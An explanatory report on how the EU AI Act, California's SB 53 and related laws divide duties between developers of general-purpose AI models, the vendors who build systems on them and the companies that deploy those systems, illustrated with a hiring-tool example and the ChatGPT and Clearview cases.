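# Governing AI models and governing AI use: how duties divide between developers and the companies that deploy AI

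## Models, systems and the companies that build and use them

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company rules that controls how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Some of these apply to the companies that develop AI models, the trained software at the core of products such as ChatGPT. Others apply to the organisations that use those models, for instance to sort job applications or check loan requests. A small number of developers supply models to thousands of other businesses, so a law has to specify which company is responsible for what. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides these responsibilities more explicitly than other laws do. It has one chapter for general-purpose models and separate chapters for the systems that companies build and use.

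### What a model is and how a developer makes one

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers and a design that determines how a computer combines them with an input to produce an output. Engineers call the numbers parameters or weights and call the design the architecture. Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between those nodes. During training, a developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights after mistakes so that later outputs come closer to the target.

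For years, most of the AI that regulators dealt with was task-specific. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers build it by collecting inputs paired with the right answers, such as past loan applications and whether each borrower repaid, and training a model to reproduce those answers. General-purpose models start with much broader training, in which the developer hides some of the words in an enormous quantity of text and trains the model to fill them in. This is called self-supervision because the text supplies its own answers. It gives the model an internal representation of language that is useful for translating, programming, summarising a CV and many other tasks for which nobody specifically trained it.

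After this long first run, called pre-training, a developer usually fine-tunes the model by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of data. Other companies can fine-tune it too. As Wang and colleagues point out, they can do so without knowing how the original developer built the model, and the original developer need not know what the fine-tuning is for. Much of the difficulty in dividing duties comes from this.

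Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like it because it is easy to estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the Act, explain that compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and the proxy has been getting worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra computing at the time of use, which training compute does not include.

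The same experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why most businesses build on someone else's model.

### From model to system

A recruiter can't use an AI model's weights until somebody adds a user interface, instructions, connections to data and perhaps filters on the output. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS describes general-purpose models as building blocks that become part of an AI system once a company combines them with components like a user interface. When ChatGPT first appeared, for example, it was a system built on the model GPT-3.5.

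Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose working definitions. Roughly, a model is trained parameters plus architecture, and a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. This imbalance has practical consequences because the AI Act assigns duties according to these two terms, and engineers and lawyers still disagree about exactly where a model ends and a system begins.

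### Four roles and one hiring tool

Under the AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role, which depends on what it does with a particular model or system. The legal wording is in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*.

A model provider develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A system provider does the same with an AI system, or puts the system into service under its own name. The Act calls both "providers", which often causes confusion. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority; people who use AI for private purposes do not count. The fourth role, the downstream modifier, is a company that changes a general-purpose model that another company developed, for instance by fine-tuning it. This term comes from the Commission's guidelines and is not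 defined in Article 3.

A retailer that receives thousands of applications for jobs in its shops might buy a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool scores each application against the job description and lists the highest-scoring ones first for a recruiter. The vendor built the tool around another company's frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, rather than training its own. It pays the model's developer for access through a programming interface (API). *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses nearly the same case, a software firm that integrates a general-purpose model into an HR screening system, to illustrate what a system provider is.

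| Company | Role | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Model provider | The training data, the weights and its own test results, but little about the jobs and applicants involved | The weights, the built-in safeguards and the terms of access |
| Software vendor | System provider | Its own instructions and tests, and whatever documentation the developer supplies | The instructions to the model, the scoring method, the interface and the choice of model |
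| Retailer | Deployer | The applicants, their scores and how the people it hired turned out | Which jobs it uses the tool for, the cut-off score and how closely recruiters check the list |

The applicants hold none of these roles, although the whole arrangement exists to judge them.

If the vendor fine-tunes the model on five years of the retailer's past hiring decisions, the vendor becomes a downstream modifier as well as a system provider. In the European Commission's reading, it also takes on a model provider's duties if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). Few modifications currently meet that test.

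Companies often hold several roles at once. A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model is both model provider and system provider, and both sets of duties apply. If the retailer's engineers built the screening tool for its own recruiters, the retailer would be both system provider and deployer. A frontier developer that bought the vendor's tool to screen its own job applicants would be an ordinary deployer of that tool, even though it also develops models.

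### Why the EU wrote two sets of rules

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* dates from April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It would have banned a few practices, put heavy requirements on systems that pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights, and required little more than transparency from some others. The duties would have fallen on the systems' providers and users. A system's category depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a brief from the Stanford University institute HAI, described the proposal as one to regulate "high-risk" AI use cases.

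This works well for the hiring tool. The vendor sells it for screening applicants, and hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive areas, so the tool is classed as high-risk.

Regulating by intended purpose works badly for the underlying model. The developer can sell the same model to a publisher of children's stories, a law firm and a software company. Wang and colleagues observe that these uses raise different concerns: material unsuitable for children, invented facts and leaked client secrets, and insecure code. None of these has much to do with discrimination in hiring. If legislators had only intended purpose to go by, they could have treated the model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, but that would have burdened the children's publisher too. Or they could have left the model out of the law, but then the vendor of a hiring tool would have had to vouch for a model whose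 training data it had never seen.

During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament, the EU's two legislative bodies, instead added a chapter on general-purpose models to the EU AI Act. The chapter came late in the process, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*, and it applies alongside the older scheme. *Recital 97*, one of the Act's introductory explanatory paragraphs, gives legal certainty as the reason for defining general-purpose models separately from AI systems.

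*AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, says the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system's risk depends largely on its use. If the vendor dropped the hiring tool and used the same model to write slogans for shop windows, the vendor and retailer would no longer have high-risk duties, but the developer's duties would stay the same. The developer's duties increase with the model's capabilities, for which training compute is the initial indicator.

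The two tracks also take effect at different times. Duties for providers of new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring will apply only from 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them in a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. For now, the developer in the example faces a greater risk of enforcement under the Act than the vendor or the retailer does.

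### The case for dividing responsibility, and a first worry

The basic argument for the split is that a company should answer for what it can know and control. Teichmann develops this argument with four principles (control, foreseeability, benefit and capability), of which the first two matter most here. Product safety law puts the main duties on manufacturers because they control the design. By the same logic, a model's developer should answer for the training data and built-in safeguards it chooses. But only the retailer can make sure that a recruiter reads the applications at the bottom of the list. Foreseeability gives a similar result. A developer can anticipate that a language model might produce disinformation or help somebody write malware, but can hardly anticipate that one retailer will set its cut-off score too high.

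Efficiency is another argument for placing duties on developers. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive data from its training. The developer can limit this once, at the source. Otherwise, every company that builds on the model must add its own overlapping safeguard, and some will do it badly.

Wang and colleagues argue that regulation should generally aim at uses and their consequences rather than at models themselves. They reason that because a general-purpose model's many uses share no purpose, rules for the model can only target technical properties such as size and compute, which are poor proxies for harm. A compute threshold might miss a misinformation bot that needed little compute and cover a harmless climate model. The Commission's guidelines address the climate example by excluding models that can only simulate weather or other physical systems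 from the general-purpose category, however much compute went into them. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on technical properties as a last resort, where rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

For hiring, this objection seems right. Testing the model alone could not reveal whether the retailer's list disadvantages people with career gaps, because that depends on the vendor's instructions and the retailer's cut-off. The objection is much weaker for dangers that exist before any vendor uses the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A rule about hiring software would not address that problem.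 The AI Act leaves discrimination in hiring mainly to the rules for systems, so the remaining objection is mainly to using compute as a measure.

Another worry is that when several companies share in building and running a system, each has only part of the knowledge and control, and none has a complete view of the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". They write about AI agents, which act with little supervision and make the problem worse, but it already applies to the hiring tool. Suppose the tool's scores turn out to be unfair to people with career gaps. The retailer may notice the pattern after a year of hiring but not know its cause. The vendor can test its instructions but cannot inspect the training data. The developer could inspect the data if it knew about the problem. All three companies might have met their legal duties without any of them finding the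 cause.

The Act addresses this by requiring the developer to pass information to the vendor, and the vendor to pass it to the retailer. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough when the information arrives late or lacks detail, or when the company with the duty has no technical means of acting on it. If the developer updates the model and the scores change, the retailer may not know about the update, even though it is supposed to monitor the tool.

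## Where a model ends and a system begins

Duties under the AI Act depend on this boundary, so companies and regulators have to be able to tell which part of a product is the model. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" itself. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool writes ten pages of instructions for the model, connects it to a file of job descriptions and trains a small add-on to the developer's weights. The vendor's legal position depends partly on which of these steps changed the model and which changed only the system around it.

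### Many definitions, mostly from one source

Sun and colleagues checked whether anyone had already distinguished AI models from AI systems. They searched three databases for academic papers published since 2012, roughly the start of modern deep learning. A paper qualified only if a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym, which filtered out papers that merely use the terms. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They went through regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, concentrating on the EU, the United States and China.

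They counted almost twice as many definitions of systems (83) as of models (43), but the count is rough because definitions that turned up in both searches were counted twice, and many were copies or paraphrases of older ones. The gap is still wide, and a plausible cause is that regulators had spent years thinking about systems. The documents that do define a model often define it only by reference to the system that contains it, which does little to separate the two.

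Most of the official definitions go back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD adapted its scheme from a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The international standards body ISO, the US standards agency NIST and the drafters of the AI Act all drew on the OECD. The OECD's wording therefore matters far beyond its own non-binding recommendations, and it changed a good deal between 2019 and 2024.

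### How the OECD's "model" grew

In 2019, the OECD's expert group described an AI system as having three elements: sensors that take in information, an "operational logic" that turns the information into an output, and actuators that act on the output. It defined a model more narrowly, as an "actionable representation" of the system's surroundings. This follows the textbook, in which a model helps a machine predict what will happen while another part decides what to do. In the hiring tool, the model would have been something like a stored picture of jobs and applicants, which the operational logic would have used to produce a score.

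The OECD merged the two ideas in 2022 to simplify them. Its new diagram replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model" and showed inputs going in and outputs coming out. The written definition still described a model as a representation, but now one that "interacts with" its environment. Sun and colleagues think this is wrong. A game-playing model, for instance, produces a probability for each possible move, and other software has to make the move.

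The OECD (2024) changed the wording again in March 2024, after member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023. Its explanatory memorandum describes a model as a core component that a system uses to make inferences, meaning to get from inputs to outputs. The OECD broadened the wording partly because the older idea of a model left out systems that learn by trial and error which action to take, without building any picture of their surroundings. But the memorandum also kept the older idea, and Sun and colleagues count five different descriptions of a model in it.

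The newer meaning suits current technology better, because a large language model does most of the system's processing itself, rather than providing a representation of the world that another component consults before acting. But if "model" covers everything between input and output, it is hard to say what else the system includes.

The OECD acknowledged in the memorandum that people interpret the word "model" differently, and it deliberately left questions of liability to national law. That was reasonable for a voluntary text. Sun and colleagues object to using the same vocabulary as the basis for a law that allocates duties. They have a point, but the Act borrowed the OECD's definition of a system and not its descriptions of a model, so the problem is more that the Act doesn't define a model than that it defines one badly.

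### A test based on trained parameters

Sun and colleagues derive three criteria from the OECD's 2024 wording. A part belongs to the model if the system needs it for inference, its parameters change during training, and those parameters usually stay fixed once the system is in use. They then reduce the criteria to two, requiring that the part be a component of the system and consist of trained parameters.

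They also count the architecture as part of the model, although it isn't trained, because weights can't produce an output without exact instructions for combining them with an input. By "architecture" they mean the full specification of the calculation, not just a general design family such as "transformer".

They run the test on the usual parts of a language-model product, all of which the hiring tool could contain.

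| Part | What it is | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that the developer's training produced | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that accompany every request, such as how to score an application | No, it is text | No |
| Retrieval database | Documents, such as the retailer's job descriptions, that the tool looks up and adds to the model's input | No, it is data | No |
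| Temperature setting | A number that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word | No, it is a setting | No |
| Output filter | A check that blocks or alters an answer before the recruiter sees it | Only if somebody trained it; a list of banned words has none | Sometimes |
| LoRA adapter | A small set of extra weights that a company trains and attaches to a model whose own weights stay frozen (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation) | Yes | Yes |

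The vendor in the opening example has therefore changed the model only by training the add-on. The ten pages of instructions and the file of job descriptions are part of the system, however much they affect the scores.

An adapter counts as part of the model because it is useless without the weights it adjusts. Sun and colleagues apply the same reasoning to "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a router sends each input to some of the model's specialised sub-networks. The router and sub-networks count as a single model because they work together on each inference and are not designed to run separately.

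The output filter is hard to classify. Taken literally, the two criteria make a filter part of the model if it is a trained classifier. Yet when Sun and colleagues discuss the AI Act, they describe filters as components of the system, not the model. Their reasoning about adapters suggests treating a trained filter as a second, smaller model in the same system, because it can usually check text from any source. This fits their definition of a system, which may contain several models.

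The distinction between model and system also applies to data. A dispute about training data concerns the model, because training on that data affects the parameters, while a dispute about data the tool looks up as it runs concerns the system. If a job applicant wants an old CV removed from a retailer's database, the retailer can delete the file. If the CV was in the developer's training data, the retailer can do nothing about it, and even the developer may be unable to remove its influence on the model.

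The test is easy to use, because a vendor or an official needs to find out only whether somebody trained the part in question, and a developer's records should settle that. But the test only identifies where a change was made and doesn't measure its effect. Companies can transform a product's behaviour without changing the model. When a Shanghai court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a sexually explicit chatbot built on another company's model, it pointed to their changes to the system prompts, their safety settings and the overall design of the interaction. By contrast, researchers did change the model when they removed the safety training from Llama 3, which is openly available, but this took only a few minutes of fine-tuning.

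### What developers sell as a "model"

Few customers receive a bare model. Developers commonly sell the weights, safety filters and a system prompt together and call the bundle a model.

Some developers have changed what they call the documents they publish with their releases. OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 in 2020, describing the model and its limits, but a "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic used "model card" up to Claude 3.5 and switched to "system card" with Claude 3.7 in 2025. Sun and colleagues read the change as a sign that the products had grown from bare models into something larger. Google DeepMind kept the older name for Gemini 3 Pro, although its "model card" covers safety filtering in the product. The titles are decent evidence that developers now test and document more than a model's weights, but they are a poor guide to what any particular document covers.

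A developer that bundles its model into a larger product might argue that it sells a system and that the rules for models don't apply. Sun and colleagues reject this argument. They hold that if the product clearly contains a general-purpose model, the company that offers it keeps a model provider's duties, whatever else is in the package. They also support a proposal that each provider should state in its documentation exactly where it considers its model to end. The vendor of the hiring tool could then see which safeguards come with the model and which it has to build. But the developer could draw the line wherever suits it, so a regulator would still need its own definition to check the developer's answer against.

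The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can follow voluntarily to show compliance with the AI Act, further blurs the boundary between model and system. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The safeguards that the Code lists as suitable include filters on inputs and outputs, staged access through an API, and tools for the companies that build on the model. These are outside the model by Sun and colleagues' definitions.

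The definition of a model determines which company has the duty, and that company may then use whatever works to fulfil it. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon is valuable even if the model's weights could still produce them, but it protects only while it stays in place. A vendor that reaches the model through the developer's API also gets the filter, whereas one that downloads openly released weights and runs them on its own servers may not. If the filter is missing, a safety result for the model and filter together no longer applies to what the vendor is using.

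### ChatGPT in Italy: a remedy for the service

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It doubted, among other things, that OpenAI had a legal basis for using personal data to train the model behind ChatGPT, then GPT-3.5. ChatGPT went offline in Italy.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete before the authority would suspend the ban. Some concerned only the service, such as an age check for users and a link to the privacy notice during registration. Others concerned training. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data to train its algorithms, stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and give people a way to object, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It also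 had to let people have false statements about themselves corrected or, where that was technically impossible, have their data erased.

None of the nine measures required OpenAI to retrain GPT-3.5 or withdraw it. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI agreed to tell users and non-users that they could object to training on their data, as the news service MLex reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT unblocked in Italy after transparency, rights pledges* (2023). The law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *At the speed of AI* (2023) that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had collected the older training data lawfully and whether it would delete that data if someone asked.

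Sun and colleagues see a mismatch in the case, because the restrictions applied to the service while the contested data had already shaped the model. This slightly understates the order's scope, since several of its measures concerned training. But those measures governed what OpenAI told people and what it did with their data from then on, and did not require it to change the parameters that earlier training had produced.

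The Garante's later penalty would not have altered the parameters either. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign, partly because the company had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training. Sun and colleagues report the fine, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on 18 March 2026, the date on their paper. The court held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case and should have transferred it to Ireland, because Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up that question (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

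OpenAI was both model provider and system provider, so the Garante could send every demand to one company. Had ChatGPT been a vendor's product built on another company's model, the vendor could have added the age check and rewritten the privacy notice in a few weeks, but it could not have given anyone a way to object to training that the other company had done. Sun and colleagues' definitions are most useful when the roles are split like this, because they help a regulator work out which company is able to comply. They don't settle what the regulator should do about personal data already in the weights.

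### Clearview: a remedy for the database

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces. It copied billions of photographs from public websites and used a trained algorithm to convert each face into a facial vector, a list of numbers that works like a fingerprint. When a police officer uploads a photo, the software converts the face in it to a vector and looks for similar ones in the database. Under Sun and colleagues' test, the algorithm is the model and the database is part of the system.

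Sun and colleagues recount that Clearview relied on this kind of distinction, maintaining that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the data. European regulators rejected that argument and found that the whole process, from copying the photos to extracting the features, broke privacy law.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued Clearview under an Illinois law on biometric data, and the two sides settled in May 2022. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database of facial vectors. For five years, it also bars Clearview from giving access to state and local agencies and private companies in Illinois. Clearview admitted no liability and may otherwise contract with whomever it likes, so it could go on selling the algorithm without the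 database, even to private companies.

Deleting a model's outputs does little lasting good if the company keeps the model and the inputs and has permission to use them. Clearview agreed in the settlement to delete its older facial vectors, but it may create them again when it operates under an exemption in the Illinois law. The plaintiffs acknowledged in the agreement that it would do so or already had. A company that still has the photographs and the trained algorithm can rebuild the vectors by running the photographs through the algorithm.

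A remedy doesn't always have to reach the model, though. The plaintiffs in Illinois objected chiefly to a private company holding people's faceprints without consent and letting others search them. A buyer of the algorithm alone can't identify a stranger from a photo unless it has its own collection of faces, so cutting off private customers' access to the database dealt with much of the harm. But in Italy, the disputed training data had already influenced the weights, and no change to the website could reverse that. A regulator has to establish where the harm comes from before it can tell whether fixing the system will be enough.

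The definitions also didn't decide the outcome for Clearview. Sun and colleagues accept that the results differed mostly because privacy laws differ between countries. Defining "model" can't settle the legal question of whether a facial vector counts as biometric data.

### Where the test runs out

Sun and colleagues limit their working definitions to neural networks and similar systems that learn by training. A program built from hand-written rules has no trained parameters, so it would contain no model under the test. They expect the approach to remain usable for five to ten years. They admit that some readers may find the boundaries arbitrary, since engineers, lawyers and companies have long used "model" and "system" loosely.

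Some cases remain open even for language models. An AI agent is clearly a system, but it's less clear whether the tools it can call, such as a web browser or a payment service, are part of that system or its surroundings. Sun and colleagues raise the same doubt about retrieval databases, although they class them as system components when a company builds them into its product. They also ask whether changing the mathematical functions inside a network, but not its weights, produces a new model. Their definition of a model includes the architecture, so this would at least change the model, but that doesn't settle whether the result is a new one.

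The same gap affects ordinary fine-tuning, where it matters most for the division of duties. The European Commission's guidelines use computing power as an indicator. They usually treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the result if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Sun and colleagues doubt that compute tracks the changes that matter, since brief fine-tuning can undo safeguards while much longer training may alter little, but they offer no threshold of their own. If the vendor trains a LoRA adapter on the retailer's past hiring decisions, it has changed the model under their test, but the test doesn't establish whether the change is large enough to make the vendor a model provider.

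## What developers of general-purpose and frontier models must do

A hiring-tool vendor that became a model provider would take on duties that have little to do with hiring. How strict those duties are depends on the model, and lawmakers in the EU, California and New York all classify models by training compute. They set different thresholds, so a model can fall under the EU's strictest rules for developers but outside the American frontier laws.

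### Which models the EU covers

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to measure, so the European Commission's guidelines give an indicative test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

The Commission chose this figure because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training set. Engineers estimate a standard language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). One billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens come to about 10^23. With the same data, 100 billion parameters would take about 10^25 and a trillion about 10^26, which happen to be the other two thresholds that matter here.

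The test can wrongly include or exclude a model. A model that only transcribes speech may use 10^24 FLOP and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, while a broadly competent model counts even if it is below the compute threshold.

The duties apply once a company places the model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Offering the model through an API, a download or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market, and so does integrating it into an app. The developer of the model behind the hiring tool therefore can't avoid the rules by selling only to software companies.

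A GPAI model belongs to the upper tier, models with systemic risk, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before the model exists.

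The developer can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The extra duties apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold, so arguing a weak case doesn't delay them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A smaller model could therefore be a candidate if half of Europe's software vendors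 had built it into their products.

Both figures can change. The 10^23 test is only the Commission's interpretation, and the Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold without a full new law. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists that threshold as under review.

### The American tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "foundation models", a category close to the EU's general-purpose models. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

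Under the law, a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies whose models are behind the frontier, although it acknowledged that those models might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

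Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage by regulation.

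Two of California's terms can mislead readers who know the EU Act. California defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of machine-based "system", in words that closely follow the OECD's definition of an AI system. This matters little because the frontier test depends on training compute. The verb "deploy" is more misleading. In SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others, so the deploying company is the developer, whereas in the EU it is the retailer that uses the hiring tool.

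New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final text uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the revenue test replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer, so fewer developers have the fullest duties.

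Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026. Most of the law's obligations also apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The EU has no revenue test for its upper tier. Suppose a start-up raises a billion dollars, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has hardly any customers yet. Once it releases the model in the EU, it has the same duties there as the largest developers. In California, it has to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a published safety framework until its revenue grows. The EU's choice makes more sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because a model is no safer when its developer has few customers. California's choice spares companies that may not have the staff for heavy compliance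 work, but training at this scale costs so much that few of them are small.

### What every general-purpose provider owes in the EU

Article 53 of the Act sets out four duties for all providers of general-purpose models. The first is to keep technical documentation of the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, but doesn't have to publish it.

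The provider also prepares separate documentation for companies, such as the hiring tool's vendor, that want to build the model into their own systems. It must supply the documentation without waiting for an official request.

Model providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved those rights, so providers need a way to detect and respect such reservations. To help meet this duty, signatories to the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice agree that their web crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file that sets out what automated visitors may copy from a website. They also agree not to bypass paywalls and to give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

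Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission's template requires the main types of data and, for material scraped from the web, the most heavily used domains. Large companies must list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content scraped. A newspaper can therefore find out whether its website was a major source, but a novelist usually can't tell whether a particular book was in the training data. The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed" to help people exercise their rights, but the template provides too little detail to help individual authors do this. A full list would help them more, but it would also reveal what developers regard as trade secrets.

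Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. For models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

These four duties require a developer to keep records, inform downstream companies, respect copyright and tell the public something about its data. They do not require it to show that its model is safe or accurate, so a developer can meet all four even if its model gives poor advice about job applicants.

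### Open-source models

The Act exempts some open-source providers from both sets of documentation and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. According to the European Commission, a provider qualifies only if it makes the weights, the architecture and information on usage public, doesn't charge for the model, and lets anyone use, modify and distribute it under the licence. In the Commission's reading, a licence doesn't qualify if it bars commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get permission.

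The exemption rests on the idea that openness already provides transparency, which is partly true. The vendor of the hiring tool could download an open model, run as many tests as it liked and keep using the same version for years, none of which it could count on through an API. But the weights don't reveal which data the developer used or how it selected them, and the public summary describes the data only broadly. The vendor therefore has more control over the model but may get less of the explanation it needs to build a high-risk system. Whether it is better off depends on how much the developer publishes voluntarily, and some developers publish a great deal.

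Open models with systemic risk are not exempt. The case for this rule is strong. A developer that discovers a danger can't take back the copies that others have downloaded, so any serious testing has to happen before release. Users can also strip out safety training in minutes, as happened with Llama 3.

### What systemic risk adds

Article 55 adds four further duties for providers in the upper tier. A provider has to:

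- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities without undue delay
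- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

Unlike the duties in Article 53, these require the developer to deal with dangers. But the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. It leaves that to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission and member states endorsed in 2025.

A provider can decline to sign the Code, but then has to explain to the Commission why its own methods are good enough. Most leading Western developers signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

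### The Code's process, step by step

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer first writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks and decide whether to go ahead with the model. It must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

The developer then identifies the model's risks. Under the Code, every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for other large-scale threats to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. This process would rarely cover unfair scores from one hiring tool.

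For each risk, the developer gathers evidence from research and past incidents, works out how harm might come about and tests the model. To assess the risk of biological weapons, for example, it might compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model. The Code requires testers to try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. It also generally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

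The developer compares the results with limits it set in advance. Its framework must define tiers of risk, normally in terms of capabilities, and state what makes each tier acceptable. A tier for biological risk might begin where a model gives a person with basic training substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and later techniques can improve a model already on sale.

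If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It may remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or limit access to trusted customers. Its security measures have to match the threats it expects, including criminals and its own employees. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the Code commits the developer to withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model.

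The AI Office should normally have a model report by the time a model is released. The report sets out the test results, the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. These conditions are especially useful to a regulator. If a developer's case depends on a filter, for example, and researchers find a reliable way around it, the AI Office can immediately ask for a new assessment.

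After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and updates its assessment when something important changes. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines for the first report. It is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a major cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

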